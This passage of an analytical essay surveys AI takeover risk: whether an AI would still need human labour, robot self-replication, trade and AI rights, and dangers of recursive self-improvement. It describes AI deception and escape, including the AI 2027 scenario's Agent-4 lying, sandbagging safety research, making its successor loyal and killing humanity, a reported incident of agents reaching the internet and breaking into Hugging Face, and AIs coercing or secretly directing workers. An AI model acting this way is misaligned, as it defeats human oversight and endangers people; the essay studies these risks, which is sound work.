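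Thorstad criticizes Turner's theorems partly because keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall far short of taking over the world. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a takeover must show that an AI would want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

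Thorstad also objects that the models describe an AI smart enough to outwit all of humanity, but with decision-making too simple to take account of the reasons against doing so. This objection is weaker, since an AI could understand those reasons perfectly and still not act on them. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but asks for an argument that the motivation would be missing. The power-seeking theorems don't provide one, so it has to come from evidence about how AIs acquire their goals.

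Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may be of little use for predicting what an AI would do, because one can't always rank an AI's options by how much power they give it. An AI that controls every chip factory isn't clearly more or less powerful than one that controls every power station. Similarly, an AI that got rid of people would gain their land but lose their labour, so whether this increased its power would depend on how much of its work they were still doing.

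## What would an AI still need people for?

If everyone died tomorrow, every AI system would stop working soon afterwards. People do most of the physical work that keeps AI running, so for now an AI with almost any long-term goal would undermine that goal by killing them. Better robots and automated factories could change that. Even then, people might still be worth trading with, and economists have an old argument for this.

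### From the data centre to the mine

An AI data centre needs a constant supply of electricity. Backup generators can cover a power cut, but somebody has to bring more fuel. The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, and they will shut down to prevent damage if pumps and fans don't carry the heat away. An AI can notice that a pump is failing and order a new one, but a technician has to fit it.

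Outside the building, other crews look after the power stations, power lines and data cables. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debate how long such work will need people. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. He thinks a robot could do 99% of many such jobs, but a person would still have to be on site for the other 1%, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies something the AI needs.

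Replacement chips come from factories, and the most important ones for AI belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Thousands of people there know things that no manual contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

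The fabs print the finest circuits with lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Earlier in the supply chain, miners dig up very pure quartz, and other companies turn it into the silicon wafers used to make chips.

An AI would also depend on institutions. Power companies supply electricity under contract, banks transfer payments, and governments grant building permits and export licences. If a court froze an AI company's accounts, its suppliers would soon stop delivering, even if every technician was willing to work.

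Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map every stage of production, work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes.

### Self-sufficient AI

Butler thought that machines would depend on us until they had reproductive organs of their own. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a modern test of this independence, under which a population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The population includes whatever robots, factories, mines and power stations it needs.

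At first, such a population could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the chips it already had. Eventually it would run out of software improvements and have to make more chips. It would also have to replace everything that broke and find new sources of materials when a mine ran out.

An AI could be clever enough to do all this and still fail the test if people hadn't given it the robots. Cotra doesn't expect this situation to last. She thinks AI companies and their suppliers will automate their work within a couple of years of being able to, because automation will make them faster and cheaper.

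She thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI controlling them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The human body also heals and can work for decades. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

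Lee's caution comes partly from watching much simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

The date when there could be 100 million humanoid robots is sensitive to how fast production grows and how long each robot lasts. Suppose companies make 10,000 this year and double production every year. They will have made 100 million after about 13 years, or after 24 years if production takes two years to double. If it doubles every year but each robot lasts only a week, there won't be 100 million working at once until about the twentieth year, and few customers would pay for robots like that in the meantime.

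Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. But he expects companies to prefer specialised machines, bolted to the factory floor, with a person nearby to do whatever the machines can't. Production could then become far more automated and still need people everywhere.

Cotra has two answers to the problem of unwritten knowledge. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so training AI to do the work of TSMC's employees would be profitable. A very capable AI could also do an unfamiliar job badly at first and learn from its mistakes. Her first answer is convincing for chip fabs but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, whose work would be less profitable to automate. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots. Language models learned to write essays, answer history questions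 and write code at around the same time, and she expects physical skills to arrive together too.

Lee's experience with delivery robots is a good reason to doubt a ten-year forecast, but it is weaker evidence about the future Cotra forecasts, in which AI does most of the engineering.

### Help without consent

An AI can need people's work without needing them to agree with its plans. A technician who fits a new pump in a data centre follows a work order and earns a wage. She probably doesn't know what the computers there are calculating, and has no particular reason to ask. An AI with money could hire her through an ordinary company. It could also forge the work order, or threaten her.

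An AI has to be self-sufficient before it can kill everyone and survive, but it might take control much earlier. Cotra thinks an AI could keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. It could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or forcing people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret.

If an AI still needed people, the number would matter a great deal. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people could keep an AI population going if they wore head cameras and the AI told them what to do through earpieces. An AI might be able to bribe or imprison a thousand people. Ten million workers in a hundred countries would be much harder to control, because those countries have governments and armies, and many of the workers could stop work if they found out what they were working for.

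Lee thinks that AI could run a society through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace the people wearing them. He also thinks this would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

### Factories that build factories

The time it would take to replace those workers depends on how fast robots can build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this *industrial explosion* to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. For a time, AI would therefore be able to outthink people but still need their physical labor.

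In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human labour. It watches workers through phones or other sensors and advises them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this might double each worker's output and that better management might triple the output of firms. The number of manual workers might also double, because office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would need new ones. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a tenfold increase in output. During this stage, AI would benefit more than ever from people's physical work but hardly at all from their thinking.

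In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long it would take the robots to double their own number:

- American manufacturers produce about half as much value each year as their buildings and equipment are worth. If all of it went into more buildings and equipment, the total would double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
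- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the speed of an average labourer who earns $40,000 a year, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly, and for cheaper labour, they put the doubling time at about a year.

Both estimates assume that robots can already do all the work. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and at one point in the note Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as "a few years".

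They expect the doublings to get faster as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Starting from 100,000 robots, it takes thirty doublings to reach the hundred trillion that Davidson and Hadshar think sunlight on Earth could power. The total time is

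$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots \approx 6 \text{ years}.$$

This is the same kind of sum as Solomonoff's, so the minimum length of a round matters again. Near the end, the robots would be doubling about every 17 hours. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. If robots could never double faster than rats, the thirty doublings would take nearly eight years. If nobody could build a factory in less than six months, the doublings would take sixteen and a half years.

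In the third stage, the machines become microscopic, since small things are quicker to build. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves within hours from common elements. Cotra thinks AI might skip the second stage. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. The AI would then need far fewer people, possibly quite suddenly.

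Lee doubts that superintelligence would replace the human body so quickly. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Replacing the human body might similarly require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. An AI could design experiments faster than any biologist but would still have to wait for cells to grow.

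Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that their calculation leaves out equipment other than robots. If one type of machine stayed expensive, it could delay everything else. Chip factories may be an example, because their cost has been doubling about every four years, although each new one also makes better chips. But Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, consider the case for recursive self-improvement stronger for physical industry than for software. Their view agrees with the odds Forethought gave for chip production.

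Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal, such as mining ore or launching something into space. If AI reached that stage, it would employ people only because it wanted to.

### Gains from trade

According to the theory of comparative advantage, you can gain from trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose an AI's robots work a combined 100 hours a day, and so do the people of a neighboring town. Both the AI and the town want solar panels and water pumps. In one hour of work, a robot can make 20 panels or 4 pumps, while a person can make 2 panels or 2 pumps.

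The robots are better at making both pumps and panels, but the AI has to give up making five panels to make one pump. The townspeople have to give up making only one panel. Suppose that each side at first divides its time equally between the two goods. Then the townspeople switch entirely to pumps and trade 100 of them to the AI for 300 panels.

| | Panels without trade | Pumps without trade | Panels with trade | Pumps with trade |
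|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Town | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

Both sides have as many pumps as before and more panels. The AI now makes only 100 pumps itself, which leaves its robots 75 hours to make panels.

The economics blogger Noah Smith applies this reasoning to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He supposes that a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by handling a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. It still makes sense to employ her, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

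Smith doesn't claim that comparative advantage guarantees anyone a job. The argument holds if something, such as a shortage of computing power, limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't predict wages or how many jobs there will be.

In the example of the town, the AI would never trade more than five panels for a pump, because it could make its own pump by making five fewer panels. If its robots learned to make 20 pumps an hour, it would make only one fewer panel for each pump, just as the town does. Neither side would then gain by trading, even though the townspeople were working as well as ever.

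### Ten cents an hour

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what this implies for wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. If an hour of someone's work takes $a$ units of computing power to replace, and each unit costs $p$, then in the long run her hourly wage $w$ obeys

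$$w \le p\,a.$$

If ten cents' worth of computing can do what a worker does in an hour, employers won't go on paying her more than ten cents an hour. She might still have a job, but she would earn a dollar for a ten-hour day.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Maintaining power lines is bottleneck work. If only people did it, growth would slow once there were no more workers to hire, so AI must eventually do it too, even if people keep helping. Supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, may stay with people permanently.

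Supplementary jobs depend on having people as customers. They could survive in an economy that people own, but a misaligned AI that owned everything would have no reason to pay for them. An AI calculating digits of π, for example, would have no use for a hotel or a string quartet.

Wages might also fall suddenly. As long as one essential job requires people, those who can do it are extremely valuable. In Smith's summary of a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, human labour works well alongside machines until the machines take over the last task, and then wages collapse. An AI's need for people could similarly stay high for years, then disappear soon after robots learned the final 1% of tasks.

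Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than the ten-cent example suggests. He shows that total wages would be no lower than before AI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so workers as a group must earn at least as much in the rest of the economy. In a version of his model where AI also does scientific research, new technology makes each unit of computing more productive. His formula then implies that wages keep rising, even though workers' share of total income falls to zero.

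The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AI needs them too. Suppose a field grows $2,000 worth of food a year, and an AI company would pay $10,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A farmer who owns the field can rent it out and buy food with the money. A farmer who pays $1,500 a year to rent it will lose it to the company. If this happens to enough fields, food will cost more than people earning ten cents an hour can afford.

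Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy too, and points out that people own these resources. He shows that wages and rents combined would rise even if wages alone fell. Smith is more worried about competition for land and energy. He compares people to horses, which lost their work to motor vehicles partly because their stables took up valuable land in cities. He wants governments to limit how much energy and land data centres can use, or to tax the owners of AI, and thinks they would do so before letting people starve.

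Smith also argues that however cheap AI becomes, the value lost by diverting it from its best use will keep rising, because a richer society finds ever more valuable things for it to do. In Restrepo's basic model, by contrast, once AI can do all bottleneck work, doubling the computing power doubles output, and the value of each extra unit of computing stays the same. The difference matters because the limit on wages would rise with the value of computing.

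But both economists assume that whoever wants a field has to pay its owner rent. A powerful enough AI could take the field without paying.

### Why trade with someone you could rob?

The AI in the earlier example gained 200 panels a day by trading with the town. If the land and energy that keep the townspeople alive could instead run robots for another 20 hours a day, the robots would make 400 panels, and the AI would do better without the town. If those resources could run the robots for only five more hours, the AI would do better to keep trading. A commenter on Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* similarly argues that if AIs can do human work with fewer resources, people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory".

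Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that comparative advantage shows how to gain from other people's labour if they go on existing, but not that keeping them alive is worth more than taking what they live on. Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the trade was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

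Yudkowsky is mainly replying to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Bernard Arnault could give up the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune by handing you $77, but he probably won't. You also couldn't sell him a biscuit for $77 if he can buy the same one elsewhere for less.

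The comparison isn't perfect, because millions of strangers would like $77 from Arnault, while the AI would have only one humanity to spare. But Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't want to spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. He accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily support them. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

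An AI with modest desires, such as one that wanted only the first trillion digits of π, might also leave people alone. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep replacing such AIs with more ambitious ones. If an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect that more ambitious AIs will exist too, though a company could make an AI work hard on its tasks without making it want unlimited resources.

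People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) interprets this as meaning that ants have nothing we couldn't take or do better ourselves, which she thinks is "broadly wrong". One obvious difference is that we can't make deals with ants. If a homeowner could offer ants sugar to clear a blocked drain or stay out of the kitchen, he might well do it, despite being far more intelligent than they are. An AI could explain to people exactly what it wanted.

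An AI wouldn't refuse to trade with us merely because it was smarter than us. But a builder who could talk to ants would still destroy a nest that was in the way of a new house, unless the ants' work was worth more to him than the site.

### Contracts and property

Governments might be able to make trade more attractive than conflict while people still have plenty to offer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that companies will build human-level AIs that pursue their own long-term goals, which will conflict with ours. They argue that, by default, the two sides will be in a prisoner's dilemma that pushes each to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict is very damaging.

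Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI that can own things and enforce a contract can sell its work and keep what it earns. It can then make many small trades with people over a long time, and it would lose all future trades if it attacked. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many animals have, would do little for human safety.

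Some invented numbers show how this could change the AI's choice. Suppose trade is worth 5 points a year to the AI, and each year the trade has a 90% chance of continuing into the next. The expected total is $5/(1-0.9) = 50$ points.

| What the AI does | If people keep the peace | If people attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace without trade | 60 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace and trades | 110 | 0 |
| Attacks | 80 | 20 |

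Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. Trade turns the game into a stag hunt, in which the AI prefers peace if it expects peace but still attacks if it expects people to attack. In the cooperate-or-act inequality, trade raises the value of cooperating. Courts that reliably enforced an AI's contracts would help the two sides trust each other.

Salib and Goldstein compare this to how economic ties promote peace between countries, and argue that the gains from trade far exceed the gains from war. But that may be true only while people have something valuable to sell. If people's work became worth 1 point a year to the AI instead of 5, its expected total value would fall from 50 to 10, making peace worth 70 and attacking 80. Restrepo's limit on wages suggests this could happen, because an hour of human work is never worth more to an AI than the computing power it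 saves.

Expecting such a change could lead to conflict before it happened. If people thought the AI would attack once it stopped needing them, they would have a reason to attack first, while they could still win. The AI could anticipate that and attack earlier too. A trading relationship with a predictable end is therefore less stable than one that might last indefinitely.

People could also sell or rent out land, factories and computing power, as Restrepo expects. Owning these protects people less than their labour does, because an AI that kills a mechanic loses her work, while one that kills a landowner can keep the land. Courts could protect the landowner only if they could enforce their judgments against the AI.

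AIs that traded with one another might want to preserve existing courts to enforce their contracts, and people might benefit from the same rules. This would help people most if there were many AIs and none could be sure of winning a fight. But a group can protect property rights for its own members and deny them to everyone else. European settlers in America used courts, contracts and title deeds to divide up land they had taken from Native Americans.

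## How could this end in catastrophe, and how likely is that?

An AI that gained nothing from trading with people might get rid of them deliberately. People could also lose their place in the world without any AI wanting it, or because a few other people did. Those who worry about such outcomes pay special attention to self-improvement. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a White House national security memorandum, the EU's AI Act and statements from the leading AI companies all highlight AI that develops new AI as a key concern. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, have warned that AI able to copy and improve itself could threaten humanity's existence within our lifetime.

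Misaligned goals, cyberattacks and mass unemployment are possible without recursive self-improvement. But recursive self-improvement could make them worse by taking away the time and early warnings people would use to deal with them.

### Why speed is dangerous

Ord gives four reasons why RSI could be extremely dangerous. Each rests on an assumption that may turn out to be false.

Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the things that create risk more than the things that reduce it. Suppose a government needs two years to write and pass a law on AI. If progress became ten times as fast, the law would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. This assumes that safeguards need more human time than new capabilities do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example where that seems true.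 AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. They think safeguards might keep up in computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly software.

Checking research also takes human time. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* describes oversight of AI agents as one of the most important factors in safe development. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more. If a million AI researchers each wrote a page of results a day and a person could check fifty pages a day, the company would need 20,000 full-time checkers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

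Ord also fears that a single misaligned AI could corrupt every later one. It would have to do this unnoticed, and all the later systems would have to descend from it. A company might prevent this by having a rival's model check each successor, unless both models had the same fault. Salib doubts whether an AI can pass on its own goals, but an AI that couldn't make its successor loyal could still leave flaws in it that made it dangerous to people.

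Faster progress could also mean bigger jumps from one model to the next, so that society never sees the milder failures in between, which give people a chance to learn. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators could then study what had happened. The argument assumes that companies wouldn't release models more often as progress sped up. If a company released one every week, each jump might be no bigger than today's, but people would still be short of time, with only a week to learn from each failure.

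The last reason is that the company or country in the lead would pull further ahead, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. This assumes rivals can't quickly copy or steal the leader's methods. Unlike the danger of corrupted successors, this danger doesn't depend on the AI having bad goals, because an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could widen the gap just as well.

### Who decides that people aren't needed?

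Writers on AI risk describe at least three ways in which people could come to harm after AI stopped needing them.

| Route | Who decides | Does it require misaligned AI? | What people lose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI | Yes | Control over how AI develops |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | No | Work, and then influence |
| Seizure of power | A few people | No | The means to restrain their rulers |

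Of the three catastrophes, only a takeover requires all five claims in the original scenario to be true. The other two catastrophes could happen even if developers learned to give AI exactly the goals they intended.

### An AI decides

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at research than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all the copies' ideas, which limits the speedup in research to about 50 times, or a year's progress every week.

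Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and usually couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 comes to want, roughly, to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It gives people's preferences about as much weight as most people give the preferences of insects.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because if it stays and keeps OpenBrain's trust, it will get to design its successor, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself, and it deliberately does bad work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. Salib would expect an AI in this position to hesitate, since it might fail to align Agent-5. In the scenario, this is a difficult technical problem, but Agent-4 solves it.

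In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them. The company could go back to a weaker model, but China is only a few months behind, and the company leaders and officials who have to choose would lose power by slowing down. In the "race" ending, they keep using the AI. It argues that competition with China is a reason to give it more to do, and the government comes to rely on it so heavily that a shutdown is very unlikely.

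In the *AI 2027* ending reposted by BMann Consulting, the AI needs people until the United States, with its help, has built enough robots. It then spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels while leaving people alone. In mid-2030, finding them "too much of an impediment", it kills nearly everyone. Its robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies for later study or revival.

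The AI's decision fits the earlier list of ways people can matter to an AI. Robots have replaced human workers, the stored brains preserve much of what people knew, and people can no longer switch anything off. They now matter to the AI only because they use land and energy.

The speed of the robot buildup is the least convincing part of the scenario's timetable. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, and the AI depends on people for about two and a half years after that. If the number of robots doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for the early part of an industrial explosion, it would grow less than sixfold in that time. If replacing human workers took twenty years, the AI and its successors would have to hide their goals for that long. A story with this many details is also very unlikely to come true as written, and the scenario describes its account of the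 AIs' psychology as speculation. It is less useful as a forecast than as a demonstration that the steps can fit together without anyone behaving very strangely.

### "Everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a much stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that OpenAI and other major companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that succeeding would end life on Earth. Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic since he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

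The book argues that because nobody chooses an AI's goals directly, it may learn goals that match its developers' wishes only in familiar conditions, like the AI that collected too many keys. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, and now they buy sweeteners that supply none. According to the book, a superintelligence with such goals could almost always achieve more by using the matter and energy that people depend on, and it would be capable enough to take them. The book also argues that developers would get only one try, because testing an AI too weak to overpower people can't establish what it would do once it was strong enough.

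The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, points to a detail in the book's takeover story. The AI comes to think in something like a different language, with different content as well as different words, so safeguards designed to detect bad thoughts miss them. The AI's subsequent actions are fairly ordinary by comparison.

Reviewers have objected to both the reasoning and the certainty. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the two men's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", and said they don't fully explain its premises. Kraus (2025) gives his verdict in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This objection has some merit, because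 if intelligence means the ability to get what one wants, a superintelligence wins any conflict by definition. But an AI could be excellent at research and still need people to replace its water pumps.

Another complaint is that nothing could prove the book wrong. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a reply from people whose critics say their work will destroy the world. They regard the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. Nobody can safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test some of the claims that lead up to it, such as that training gives AIs goals their developers didn't intend.

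The claim that people get only one try depends heavily on how AI capability grows. If it grows in small steps, some misaligned AIs may act too early and fail, especially if they expect their developers to replace them, and people would learn something from those failures. If the jumps are as large as Ord fears, people might not get that chance. An AI might also be satisfied with limited resources, or care a little about people and need little of what they use. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer some of these points, but catastrophe is nearly certain only if none of these possibilities would prevent it. Showing that any one of them is sure to protect people would be just as hard as showing that none would.

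### Nobody decides

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that present trends and incentives could cause people to lose their influence over the economy, the state and other large systems. They argue that this catastrophe could happen without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough in AI.

Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, a hospital that keeps those people healthy helps to pay for itself. If AI companies later provide 95% of the revenue, a power station for a data centre does more for the budget than the hospital. The government could then move money from the hospital to the power station even if no minister disliked patients. Similarly, a company that kept its human staff out of kindness would lose business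 to one that replaced them with AI.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this route to its end, where people have lost paid work to AI and can't afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs directly. Moravec described an older version of the same idea, in which robot industries price people out of energy and space.

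Governments already look after many people who do no paid work. Pensioners, for example, do well in many democracies because they vote. But elections depend on officials who count the votes and on police and soldiers who accept the result. If AI did those jobs, people would have less power to make a government respect an election it had lost.

Another reply is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. Mass unemployment might interrupt it, for instance by provoking strikes, bankruptcies or new laws. A slow process also gives people many chances to stop it, at least while they still have votes and savings.

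People could also ask their own AIs how to keep their influence, which would help if ordinary citizens had systems as good as those used by companies and governments. But advice wouldn't remove competitive pressure, which can force a company to follow a trend even when it knows where the trend is leading. People could lose their influence without recursive self-improvement, but self-improvement would shorten the time between the first lost jobs and the point at which people could no longer object.

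### A few people decide

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil money has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, which economists call the resource curse. AI that did most of the work would similarly give its owners less reason to educate people or listen to them. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, avoided the curse, and its people have benefited enormously.

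Drago and Laine's argument resembles gradual disempowerment, but people at the top could also seize power deliberately. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute" everyone else. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, but an AI that controlled the weapons would refuse only if its developers had trained it to. If AI also ran the ministries, someone trying to seize power would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden wrote about this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups.

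Solving the alignment problem wouldn't remove the danger and could even increase it. In the other ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and catches its AI's misalignment. It then builds a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and government officials, giving them power over the fate of humanity. They use that power fairly well, but nothing forces them to. AI 2027 warns that such rulers could rely on loyal AIs and ignore the law, the public and even their former allies.

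Who could do this depends partly on which loop speeds up first. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects a software-only explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also required better chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required far more factories as well, China and the Gulf states would probably be heavily involved. Forethought thinks these slower loops, which would spread power more widely, are also the most likely to keep accelerating.

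Countries might fight before anyone had a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues think a rival could threaten or attack a country that was about to gain a decisive lead.

Human rulers would probably be less likely than an indifferent AI to let everyone die, because they have families and usually care what others think of them. But their rule might last much longer than past dictatorships, many of which fell when soldiers or workers stopped cooperating.

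### What researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. They found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers also defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which today's systems already do.

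In 16 of the interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth, often about the supply of computing power. The most common worries were quite general. In 18 interviews, people said that automated research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that society couldn't adapt fast enough. People raised the concentration of power in six interviews, and the loss of human relevance or jobs in six.

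Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. But believers are more likely to join such companies, which have investors to impress. Academics have the opposite incentive. One said that a colleague who raised the subject might look like "a bit of a crackpot".

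A year later, Chan and colleagues published their paper, whose 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They describe the evidence that this could set off an intelligence explosion as "preliminary". If the returns to research stayed as high as some historical estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They list "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" among the possible results of losing control.

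They don't put a probability on that, and they list reasons why it might not happen. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow even a generally superhuman AI, and AI could also speed up safety research. The list of names is good evidence that the worry is now respectable, including among people building the systems. It adds less to the evidence for an explosion, because Davidson, Eth and Anton Korinek, who helped write the paper, also produced some of the models the paper relies on.

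Paul Christiano's change of mind is perhaps more informative, because he has long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who was about to join the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His forecast of gradual progress has held up fairly well so far, so his alarm suggests that gradual progress is not necessarily safe.

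Even people who agree that RSI is dangerous may imagine very different outcomes. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had three levels of change in mind:

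- AI stays mostly in the digital world but hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily than today.
- AI acts in the physical world through robots and factories, for reasons that people can still follow.
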